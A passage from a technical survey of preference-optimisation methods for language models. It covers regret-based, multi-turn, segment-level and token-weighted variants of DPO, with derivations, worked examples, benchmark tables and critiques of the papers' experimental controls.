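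*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that the optimal advantage does not exactly equal negated regret. The optimal advantage assumes that every action after the current one will be optimal. If a weaker policy produced the segment, the regret also includes that policy's later mistakes. Treating such data as though an optimal policy had produced it can misdirect training.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, work this out for KL-regularised training. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data. The negated regret of a step is then

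$$\beta\Big[h^*_t - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_{t+l})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_{t+l})\big)\Big].$$

The extra term lowers the score of a step if the data-generating policy is likely to go wrong afterwards. Computing it exactly would require many continuations from every step. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), instead uses the rest of the observed response as a single sample and replaces the discounted sum with a plain average, so $\gamma$ drops out of the implementation. A version called RePO_det needs no record of $\mu$. (The paper sets its score equal to the regret itself. The logistic loss needs the negated regret, so an implementer has to reverse the sign.)

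RePO was tested by training Qwen3 4B on about 16,000 chat pairs written by four Qwen models. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 55.1%, compared with 52.3% for KTO and 32.9% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, KTO scored 63.9%, RePO 60.1% and DPO 44.5%. In a separate run on mathematics data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 67.4% for KTO, 65.5% for RePO and 56.7% for DPO. KTO uses neither regret nor an estimate of $\mu$, so its similar scores are a reason to doubt that regret explains RePO's gains. The DPO baseline is also unstable, since another table in the paper reports 63.7% on MATH for the same model after DPO.

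### What random replies leave behind

Unlike a model that writes a single response, an agent that uses a website or talks to someone receives replies that it doesn't choose. The next value in the token identity then becomes an average over possible replies, as in Kim and colleagues' version:

$$\beta h^*_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big] - V(s_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is a whole turn and $h^*_t$ is its log-ratio. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and summing over a finished session gives

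$$\sum_t\gamma^t r_t = \beta\sum_t\gamma^t h^*_t + V(s_0) + \sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The last sum is luck. It is zero on average, but it differs between the two sessions in a pair, so it doesn't cancel.

Suppose an agent searches an online shop, and the right product appears half the time. If it appears, the agent buys it and earns 1; otherwise it earns 0. Two sessions can then contain the same search and equally good later decisions but earn different rewards. The search has the same log-ratio in both sessions, so it cancels in the loss. To fit the preference label, training has to raise the probability of the later turns in the lucky session and lower it in the unlucky one.

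The regret model leaves no such residual, because the advantage already averages over the replies. But this helps only if the labels reflect the quality of decisions. Many agent datasets rank sessions automatically by their final score, which depends partly on luck. Collecting several sessions from the same point and averaging their scores would reduce the problem with any loss.

### Weighting the turns of a session

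*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that DPO's partition function cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the current state. This claim holds only when replies are random or sessions are incomplete. With deterministic transitions and finished sessions, the partition function cancels by the same telescoping sum as for tokens.

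DMPO changes the penalty. Instead of comparing the two models' choices in each state, it compares their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The optimal solution would be

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

and this $Z$ is a single constant for all states. Solving for the reward leaves one $\beta\log Z$ per turn. Sessions of different lengths contain different amounts of it, so DMPO divides each session's discounted reward by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is now its number of turns. Each session then contributes exactly one $\beta\log Z$, and the two cancel.

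The environment's reply probabilities are the same for both models, so they cancel in the ratio of occupancy measures. What remains at turn $t$ is the sum of all log-ratios up to that turn. An early turn's log-ratio therefore appears in many terms and a late one's in few. Collecting them gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\phi(t,T_w)\,h^w_t - \beta\sum_t\phi(t,T_l)\,h^l_t\Big), \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

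At $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights for a five-turn session are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\phi(t,T)$ approaches $(T-t)/T$, and the weights become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. So DMPO favours early turns even without discounting and never reduces to DPO summed over the session. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts.

Usually no policy can produce the optimal occupancy measure $d^*$. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, the reference model spends 0.25 of its time choosing the right method and 0.25 acting after it. The formula for $d^*$ multiplies the time spent on one of the later actions by $e$, because that action earns the reward, and leaves the time spent choosing the method unchanged. Before rescaling, the agent would have to act after the right method 0.46 of the time while choosing that method only 0.25 of the time.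 Shi and colleagues acknowledge that including the whole history in the state restricts the possible solutions, and they call DMPO a good approximation.

They tested it on a simulated shop (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The chosen sessions came from experts and the rejected ones from the fine-tuned model. In the noisy setting, the rejected sessions often contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The scores are average rewards over three random seeds, and "unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks:

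| Test | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO won eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by one or two points. The largest difference in the table is its loss to DPO on ALFWorld's seen tasks with Llama 2, a gap of about six of 140 tasks. After the researchers removed the noisy sessions, DMPO with Llama 2 scored 0.701 on WebShop and 0.724 and 0.617 on ScienceWorld's seen and unseen tasks. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation), which applies the DPO loss to whole sessions and gathers new ones during training, scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611 on the same tasks. This comparison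 left out ALFWorld.

On WebShop, a smaller $\gamma$ worked best with noisy data and a larger one with clean data. This may be because repetitive text tends to build up late in a failed session, and a small $\gamma$ gives that text little weight. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected sessions got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. Filtering out the bad sessions would address the same problem more directly, and doing so raised DMPO's scores.

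### Comparing segments of equal length

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) objects that DMPO counts the discount twice, in the occupancy measure and again in the preference model. This seems too strong, because the factor inside the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio between the two models. The remaining factor reflects an assumption that annotators value later rewards less. *SDPO* also objects, correctly, that DMPO divides by length without justification. The division means that annotators compare average rewards instead of totals, and DMPO adopts it only because it makes $Z$ cancel.

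Their own method, segment-level DPO (SDPO), compares segments with the same number of turns, so that $Z$ cancels without any division:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\big(h^w_t - h^l_t\big)\Big).$$

The sum runs from turn $e$, where the agent made its mistake, to turn $e+k$. It isn't a rigorous consequence of the occupancy-measure objective, although Ma and colleagues present it as one. In that objective, the reward at each turn contains all the log-ratios up to that turn, so a three-turn segment should have weights of 3, 2 and 1, but SDPO weights all three turns equally. The regret model does justify equal weights, and it doesn't require segments of equal length.

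The way SDPO builds its pairs may matter more than the formula. GPT-4o finds the faulty turn in a failed conversation, and the agent then tries again five times from just before that turn. GPT-4o picks the part of the best attempt that made the difference, and SDPO pairs it with an equally long part of the failed conversation. Both conversations are identical up to the mistake, so earlier luck cannot explain the difference between them. Ma and colleagues note that a session that starts afresh may score better only because the other speaker behaved differently.

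They tested the method on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations, in which GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieves its goal from 0 to 10. The agents were based on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Goal score, talking to a copy of itself | Goal score, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 |
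| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

ETO and DMPO trained on the same pairs here, so comparing them is the cleanest available test of DMPO's turn weights. They scored nearly the same, and the weights made no difference. SDPO scored higher, but its lead could come from its different loss, its different data, or both. GPT-4o helped build that data and also rated the results. Each score comes from a single test run.

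Ma and colleagues also varied the segment lengths. Segments of three turns on each side scored 8.40 in self-chat, and segments whose length GPT-4o chose scored 8.56. Training collapsed with three rejected turns against one chosen turn, and with five against three. The model still worked when the chosen segment was longer, scoring 7.77 for one rejected turn against three chosen turns and 8.07 for three against five. They attribute the failures to the uncancelled $Z$. Another possible cause is that a longer rejected segment has more tokens whose probability training can lower, which can reduce the loss without making any good response more likely.

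## Weighting tokens by scores computed before training

Discounting weights a token by its position alone, so a wrong digit and a comma at the same position count equally. Several methods instead score every token in the dataset before training and then keep the scores fixed. They share a procedure:

1. Choose a source of scores, such as a pair of models, a pair of prompts or a table of token counts.
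2. Run every chosen and rejected response through it and store one number per token.
3. Convert each number into a weight $w_t$ and train with the weights as constants.

Most of these methods use the DPO loss with a weight on each log-ratio:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w^w_t h^w_t - \beta\sum_t w^l_t h^l_t\Big).$$

The weighted loss is ordinary DPO when every weight is 1. Stored weights add almost no computation to a training step, so the extra computation is in producing the scores. If the scorer is a language model, it has to split text into the same tokens as the policy, or its scores will not match the policy's tokens. Fixed scores also do not adjust as the policy changes.

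### Scores from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, score each token with a model $\pi^+$ that leans towards good responses and a model $\pi^-$ that leans towards bad ones. With $q_t = \log\frac{\pi^+(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(a_t\mid s_t)}$ as the score, the weight is

$$w_t = k\,\exp\big(\mu\,\mathrm{clip}(q_t, L, U)\big).$$

They set $k = 1$, $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, with $\mu = 1$ for chosen tokens and $\mu = -1$ for rejected ones. A chosen token therefore gets more weight if the good model gives it a higher probability than the bad model does, and a rejected token gets more weight if the bad model gives it the higher probability. Clipping keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the loss.

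There are three versions, which build the pair of models differently:

- The prompt version uses one model with two system prompts, such as "harmless assistant" and "harmful assistant", and needs no training.
- The fine-tuning version trains one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.
- The DPO version trains one copy with DPO on the original labels and another with the labels swapped.

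Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8, the chosen response is "The answer is 56" and the rejected one is "The answer is 54". With one token per word and some made-up scores, the weights are:

| Token | Score | After clipping | Weight in the chosen response | Weight in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| is | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
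| 56 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.48 | – |
| 54 | −2.0 | −0.5 | – | 1.65 |

If training has given "answer" and "is" log-ratios of 0.1, "56" a log-ratio of 0.5 and "54" one of −0.5, DPO's gap $\Delta$ is 1.0 and the weighted gap is 3.0. Nearly all the increase comes from "56" and "54". Their scores are equal and opposite, but the clipping limits are not symmetric, so the right answer gets 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one.

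The name refers to importance sampling, which reweights examples from one distribution to estimate an average over another. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every prefix. To get the closest such dataset to the real one, they divide the real probabilities by $w_t$, so their objective divides each token's advantage by $w_t$. This is equivalent to multiplying the KL strength by $w_t$, so the optimal policy moves least on the tokens the method is meant to concentrate on.

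The full loss also subtracts $\beta[D_w(y_w) - D_w(y_l)]$ from the margin, where $D_w(y)$ is the weighted sum of the reverse KL at each prefix. The paper describes the result as TDPO with token weights, but TDPO₁ uses a forward KL with the opposite sign. The paper's appendix prints the forward KL without changing the sign, so the main text is the better guide for implementation. Removing these terms lowered the main safety score by only 1.4 points, so they are probably not worth the memory they use.

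### What TIS-DPO's controls show

The main tests used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. The scores are the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, rated as safe:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| KTO | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuning | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO | 96.7% | 98.7% |

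The DPO version needs about three times the computation of one DPO run. Training DPO for three epochs instead of one raised its Llama 2 score to only 79.8%, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. Helpfulness scores hardly changed. On general chat, with Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.6 with DPO to 7.3 with this method.

Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. With Llama 2, the prompt version and TDPO have identical values on all eight automatic measures across the two safety datasets. On the Anthropic dialogues, the DPO version's safety score is 92.6% for both Llama 2 and Mistral.

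Liu and colleagues also replaced the scores in experiments with Llama 2. With every weight set to 1, the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 74.9%, almost the same as with plain DPO. With random weights it fell to 21%. The random test is especially harsh because they drew the weights between $L$ and $U$, so about a quarter would be negative, and a negative weight trains the model to avoid tokens in the chosen response.

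Neither control tests whether the weights are on the right tokens. The clipping limits allow weights of up to 4.48 for chosen tokens but only 1.65 for rejected tokens, so the loss can put more emphasis on making chosen responses more likely than on making rejected ones less likely. That alone might explain why the weighted reward of chosen responses rose during training, whereas their reward under DPO fell. A better control would shuffle the real weights among the tokens of each response, which would keep this imbalance but remove the information about individual tokens.

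Some direct evidence suggests that the scores are informative. The words that GPT-4 picked out as making a response harmless had an average percentile rank of 88 among the DPO version's weights and 69 among the prompt version's. But the weights also tended to rise over the course of long responses, both chosen and rejected. Multiplying them by a decay factor of 0.995 per token raised the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 97.9%.

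### Scores from a model already trained with DPO

TGDPO needs only one scoring model. Zhu and colleagues first train a model with ordinary DPO and take its implicit reward for each token,

$$\hat r_t = \hat\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the KL strength from that first run. They then train a fresh policy on the weighted loss with

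$$w^w_t = 1 + \alpha\hat r^w_t, \qquad w^l_t = 1 - \alpha\hat r^l_t.$$

A token in the chosen response gets extra weight if the DPO model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and less weight if the probability is lower. The derivation requires positive weights, so $\alpha$ has to be small. With the paper's settings for Llama 3.2 3B, $\alpha = 2$ and $\hat\beta = 0.1$, a chosen token with a log-ratio below −5 gets a negative weight, which an implementation should clip.

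Zhu and colleagues use a theorem to justify dropping the leftover normalising terms, which do not depend on the policy. They use the same theorem to "recover" R-DPO from DPO, because R-DPO's length penalty does not depend on the policy either. But R-DPO trains models to write shorter responses than DPO does, so constants inside the log-sigmoid do affect training.

The experiments used on-policy pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, and the win rates below are not length-controlled. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that labelled the pairs. The last column gives the weight that the published settings imply for a chosen token that DPO made about seven times more likely, a log-ratio of 2:

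| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO → TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → TGDPO | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7% → 43.9% | 30.4% → 34.3% | 1.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 42.5% | 36.2% → 40.5% | 1.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% → 35.8% | 23.2% → 25.4% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 43.0% | 26.4% → 30.7% | 1.1 |

In the first two rows, the weights are so close to 1 that the printed loss is almost the same as DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the value TGDPO used. Yet in the first setting, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, nine points below TGDPO, and weights this close to 1 can't plausibly explain the gap. The released code may scale the rewards differently, so anyone reimplementing the method should check it before relying on the formula. The Llama 3.2 result is the best evidence for the weighting, because the weights there are large enough to matter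 and DPO used the same $\beta$.

Zhu and colleagues did not test random scores, but they did compare scores taken from two DPO models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%. The resulting TGDPO models had win rates of 42.8% and 43.9%. They present this small gap as evidence that TGDPO is robust to the quality of the token rewards, but a small gap would also be expected if the rewards contributed little.

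### Scores from prompts for a better and a worse rewrite

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get their scores from the reference model, without training another one. They write two prompts that contain the whole response. One asks for a better version of it and the other for a worse version. They then feed the original response back in as though it were the rewrite, and compare the probabilities of each token:

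$$\hat r_t = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\Big) - \tfrac12.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that token. The score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and scoring a response takes two forward passes.

T-REG leaves the DPO loss as it is and adds a regulariser that raises the probability of high-scoring tokens and lowers that of low-scoring ones, in both responses:

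$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big)\Big[\sum_t\hat r^w_t\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t) + \sum_t\hat r^l_t\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is DPO's own weight for the pair, so the regulariser fades as the pair becomes well ranked. Because DPO's gradient has the same factor, adding the regulariser multiplies each chosen token's gradient by $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ and each rejected token's by $1-\alpha\hat r_t$. These are TGDPO's weights with a different score, except that the pair's weight still comes from the unweighted margin. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so the multipliers stay between 0.75 and 1.25.

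They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on on-policy UltraFeedback pairs and tested several variants:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| T-REG | 50.8% | 40.3% |
| T-REG with scores from a DPO model | 49.8% | 36.9% |
| T-REG without the pair weight | 48.0% | 35.1% |
| DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen response | 46.0% | 32.7% |

On Gemma 2 9B, the gains over DPO were smaller, at 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Adding the regulariser to SimPO raised scores by 1.0 to 1.3 points on each benchmark with both models.

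The supervised term is the closest here to a uniform score, since it raises every chosen token equally. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from selecting high-reward tokens. But their supervised term has no pair weight, and T-REG without its pair weight hardly improved on DPO either. They did not test random scores. The third row is more informative because it changes only the source of the scores. Token scores from the prompts and from the DPO model worked about equally well on AlpacaEval 2, and those from the prompts did 3.4 points better on Arena-Hard.

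### Keeping some tokens and dropping the rest

A weight can also be all or nothing. In selective preference optimisation (SePO), which Kailai Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, a DPO-trained scoring model, which can be much smaller than the policy, assigns each token an implicit reward. Training then keeps the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one, typically 30% of each. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the tokens it keeps, and up to scaling factors, the loss is

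$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t) - \sum_{t\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big).$$

This loss has no reference model, so the only extra computation is training the small scorer and running it once over the data. In Zhou and colleagues' re-run on Llama 3 8B, SePO scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.5 points above DPO, and 33.1% on Arena-Hard, 2.8 points below DPO. They did not run the obvious control of selecting a random 30% of tokens.

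Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, drop the scoring model altogether. They count how often each vocabulary item appears in the first 4,000 training pairs, in chosen and rejected responses alike, and set

$$w(a) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ makes up more than } 0.2\% \text{ of all tokens}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

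The loss is the weighted DPO loss above. About 50 items exceed the threshold, mostly words such as "the" and "and", punctuation and formatting marks. They stay in the model's input, but the loss excludes their log-ratios. With Llama 3's tokeniser, this leaves out 36% of the tokens in held-out responses. The only extra computation is the count.

The argument for the mask is that frequent tokens appear in both responses of a pair and are little help in identifying which was preferred. Saini and colleagues tested this by removing tokens from responses and scoring what was left with PairRM, a reward model. Its preferences matched human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 51.7% on the frequent tokens alone and 61.4% on the rest. Deleting the same number of random tokens gave 56.7% agreement, so the frequent tokens seem to carry less information than average. However, a reward model's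 scores on incomplete text are only indirect evidence about which tokens a policy should learn from.

The mask raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 50.4% to 53.1% on Llama 3 8B and from 49.7% to 52.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. Arena-Hard scores rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points. In the same Llama runs, SePO scored 50.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and TGDPO 52.0%. The TGDPO figure may belong to another method, because Saini and colleagues wrongly describe TGDPO as a forward-KL regulariser.

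Their ablations on Llama 3 8B are less reassuring than the main result:

| Items with zero weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| 50 random | 50.2% |
| 50 of medium frequency | 49.7% |
| 50 of low frequency | 49.6% |

The random mask is a poor control because it removes too few tokens. Llama 3 has about 128,000 vocabulary items, and 50 random ones hardly ever appear in the data, so that run is almost ordinary DPO. A fair control would remove random items until they also covered about 36% of the tokens. Saini and colleagues built such sets for Qwen's tokeniser, averaging about 21,000 items each, but used them only to measure how much the chosen and rejected responses overlap. They did not train a model with these sets removed.

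The threshold results are harder to explain. Removing the 25 most frequent tokens scored two points below DPO, though it should have captured part of the benefit if frequent tokens were mainly noise. Removing 100 scored nearly eight points below DPO. A peak this narrow suggests large variation between runs, or a threshold that happened to suit this benchmark. The mask also reduces the total weight on a response by about a third, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. DPO's best $\beta$ in their search was 0.01, the smallest they tried, so an even smaller value might have closed some of the gap.

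The list of masked tokens is worth checking before using the mask. When Saini and colleagues repeated the count for Llama 3 with longer responses, the list included the digits 1 to 4 and the end-of-text token. In mathematics, such a mask could drop the one wrong digit that decided the preference.

### Why these weights are not KL strengths

None of these weights is an exact KL strength, because each depends on more than the prefix:

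| Method | What the weight depends on besides the prefix | Work before training |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | The token and which response won | Two training runs or two prompts, then two scoring passes |
| TGDPO | The token and which response won | One DPO run and a scoring pass |
| T-REG | The token, which response won and the rest of the response | Two scoring passes |
| SePO | The token, which response won and the rest of the response | One DPO run, often on a small model, and a scoring pass |
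| Frequent-token mask | The token | A count over 4,000 pairs |

TIS-DPO's derivation assumes at one step that the weight does not depend on the token, but its formula computes the weight from the token. T-REG's DPO term has a KL interpretation on its own, but the regulariser moves the optimum away from DPO's. SePO has no reference model, so it has no KL penalty to interpret.

In TIS-DPO and TGDPO, a token's weight depends on which response won, which matters when both responses open with the same words. Those tokens have the same prefixes and log-ratios, so in DPO they cancel and the loss doesn't directly change their probabilities. In the TIS-DPO example, "is" has a weight of 0.82 in the winning response and 1.22 in the losing one, and the remaining −0.40 pushes its probability down. In TGDPO, the remainder is $2\alpha\hat r_t$. Training therefore shifts the shared opening towards tokens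 the scorer scores highly, even though the preference label contains no information about that opening. The frequent-token mask avoids this because it gives a token the same weight in both responses.

This effect should be strong in *TD-DPO*, where Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers in practice dialogues for autistic children. They had GPT-4.1 build pairs of short responses that differ by small edits. A text comparison then sets the weights in the rejected response, at 2 for tokens that differ and 0.5 for tokens that both responses share. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1, so the rejected response cancels only half of the upward push on a shared opening, and the remaining half acts much like a supervised loss term on that opening.

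On 182 test dialogues, Qwen2.5 7B avoided such agreement 92.3% of the time when trained with TD-DPO and 86.8% with DPO, a difference of ten dialogues. Two other models gained 9 to 10 points. Responses became longer and more repetitive with DPO but not with TD-DPO. Lai and colleagues attribute this to TD-DPO's smaller updates on shared tokens, which they measured, but a supervised training signal on the shared opening could also keep the model's language stable. Comparing TD-DPO with DPO plus a supervised term on the shared tokens would help separate the two explanations.

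## Weighting tokens by signals computed during training

Several methods take token weights from the policy itself, or from a small network trained alongside it. These weights can change as the policy does, unlike scores stored before training, which describe a fixed model. Most of these methods add little computation to DPO because the forward pass already produces the probabilities they need.

Weighting tokens by the policy's own signals creates a feedback loop. A token's weight affects how fast its log-ratio grows, and the log-ratio helps set its next weight. Suppose two tokens have weights that are proportional to the size of their log-ratios and average 1. If a few noisy steps leave the first with a log-ratio of 0.02 and the second with 0.01, their weights are 1.33 and 0.67. The first token's coefficient in the loss is then twice the second's, so a gap that arose from noise tends to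 widen.

Training can also lower the loss by changing the token weights instead of the policy. If two tokens in the chosen response contribute +1 and −1 to the margin, equal weights give a total of 0, but weights of 1.9 and 0.1 give 1.8 with the same policy. Any method that lets gradients flow through its token weights needs a way to prevent this.

### How token importance drifts during a run

*Se-DPO* provides evidence that fixed scores become outdated during training. It trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with ordinary DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples, saved 15 checkpoints, and at each one ranked the tokens of 200 examples by the size of the implicit reward, $|\hat r_t| = \beta|h_t|$. The top tokens from early and late in the run overlapped by only 56%. In a separate run of the paper's own method, the 20% of tokens with the largest weights at the start and at the end overlapped by 33.6%, compared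 with 20% expected by chance.

The rankings also grew steadily more similar to the final one, which the paper describes as gradual stabilisation. Some of this increase is automatic, because the last ranking is compared with itself and a decaying learning rate makes the later checkpoints nearly identical. Log-ratios also start at zero, so the first rankings are mostly noise. The changes in ranking are a good reason not to freeze scores taken early in a run, but they are weaker evidence against using scores from a finished DPO model, as TGDPO and SePO do.

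### Reward size over noise

*Se-DPO* derives its weights, which it calls token credit, from a statistical argument. Let each implicit reward be a true reward plus independent noise, $\hat r_t = r^*_t + \epsilon_t$, where the noise has variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weighted sum $\sum_t c_t\hat r_t$ then has variance $\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2$. Minimise this while holding the total signal $\sum_t c_t|r^*_t|$ constant, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2c_t\sigma_t^2 = \lambda|r^*_t|$, so

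$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

If two tokens have equal true rewards and noise variances of 1 and 4, credits of 1 each give a total variance of 5. The formula gives credits of 1.6 and 0.4, which keep the same signal and cut the variance to 3.2.

The constraint is a weak point in the argument because it depends on the size of each reward but not its sign. A chosen token with a large negative reward therefore gets a large credit, even though it lowers the margin. When credits are unequal, the sum also no longer estimates the response's total reward, which the Bradley-Terry model compares.

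Neither quantity in the formula can be observed directly, so *Se-DPO* uses the current $|\hat r_t|$ for the reward size and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, $H_t$, as a proxy for the noise. When this entropy is high, a small change in the policy can change the log-ratio a lot. To test this, the researchers measured how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. But that variation includes any learning still under way as well as noise, and the argument for updating the weights assumes that such changes in the reward are meaningful.

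### The calibration network and its safeguards

Using $|\hat r_t|/H_t$ directly would give enormous credits wherever the entropy is close to zero. The relation between entropy and noise was also weaker for tokens with large rewards. Se-DPO therefore learns the mapping with a network $f_\phi$ that has two inputs, 16 hidden units and one non-negative output, or 65 parameters in all. Training goes as follows:

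1. For roughly the first 4% of steps, set every credit to 1 and train with ordinary DPO.
2. After that, compute $|\hat r_t|$ and $H_t$ for each token from the forward passes of the policy and the reference model.
3. Feed both numbers to the network to get a raw credit $\tilde c_t = f_\phi(|\hat r_t|, H_t)$.
4. Divide each raw credit by the average over its response, so that the credits $c_t$ have a mean of 1.
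5. Update the policy and the network together on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c^w_t\hat r^w_t - \sum_t c^l_t\hat r^l_t\Big).$$

The warm-up lets the log-ratios become informative before they affect the weights. The unit mean keeps the total weight on a response equal to DPO's. Without it, the network could reduce the loss by inflating the credits, because multiplying them all by ten lowers the loss on every correctly ranked pair. *Se-DPO* instead justifies the unit mean by saying that the network could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking every credit towards zero, but that would only return the loss to its starting value of 0.693.

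As another safeguard, the network's inputs include the size of a reward but not its sign or which response was preferred. In the example with contributions of +1 and −1, the network gives both tokens the same credit unless their entropies differ.

Fixing the mean credit at 1 still does not cap any single credit, so one token in a 500-token response could take a credit of 500. The network is also trained to lower the preference loss, and nothing constrains its output to follow the variance formula. The published algorithm shows no stop-gradient on $|\hat r_t|$ where it enters the network. Without one, the policy can lower the loss by raising its own credits, so implementers should add it.

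The results depend heavily on the warm-up. These are scores for Llama 3.2 3B, where DPO reached 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.2% on Arena-Hard:

| Warm-up | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| 4% of steps | 34.2% | 32.6% | 28.8% |
| 20% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 25.2% |

On Arena-Hard, two of the four settings did slightly worse than DPO. A 50% warm-up also beat a 20% one on all three measures, which suggests that much of these differences is variation between runs.

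### Why a large credit is not a looser KL penalty

*Se-DPO* presents its credits as a way of sharing out a KL budget. It starts from an objective with a separate KL strength $\beta_t$ for each token and solves it to get

$$r_t = \beta_t h_t + \beta_t\log Z_t,$$

which is correct for a policy that looks only at the current token's reward. It then defines $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, so that a large credit stands for a small penalty and more freedom to move. Substituting this into the equation above puts $\beta h_t/c_t$ in the margin. The loss contains $c_t\beta h_t$ instead, so the fraction is upside down.

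Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a token should have half the usual penalty, so $\beta_t = 0.05$ and $c_t = 2$. The log-ratio has a coefficient of 0.05 in the paper's equation but 0.2 in its loss, which is twice the usual penalty if read as a KL strength. For an advantage of 0.1, the optimal log-ratio would be 2 with the intended coefficient and 0.5 with the one in the loss.

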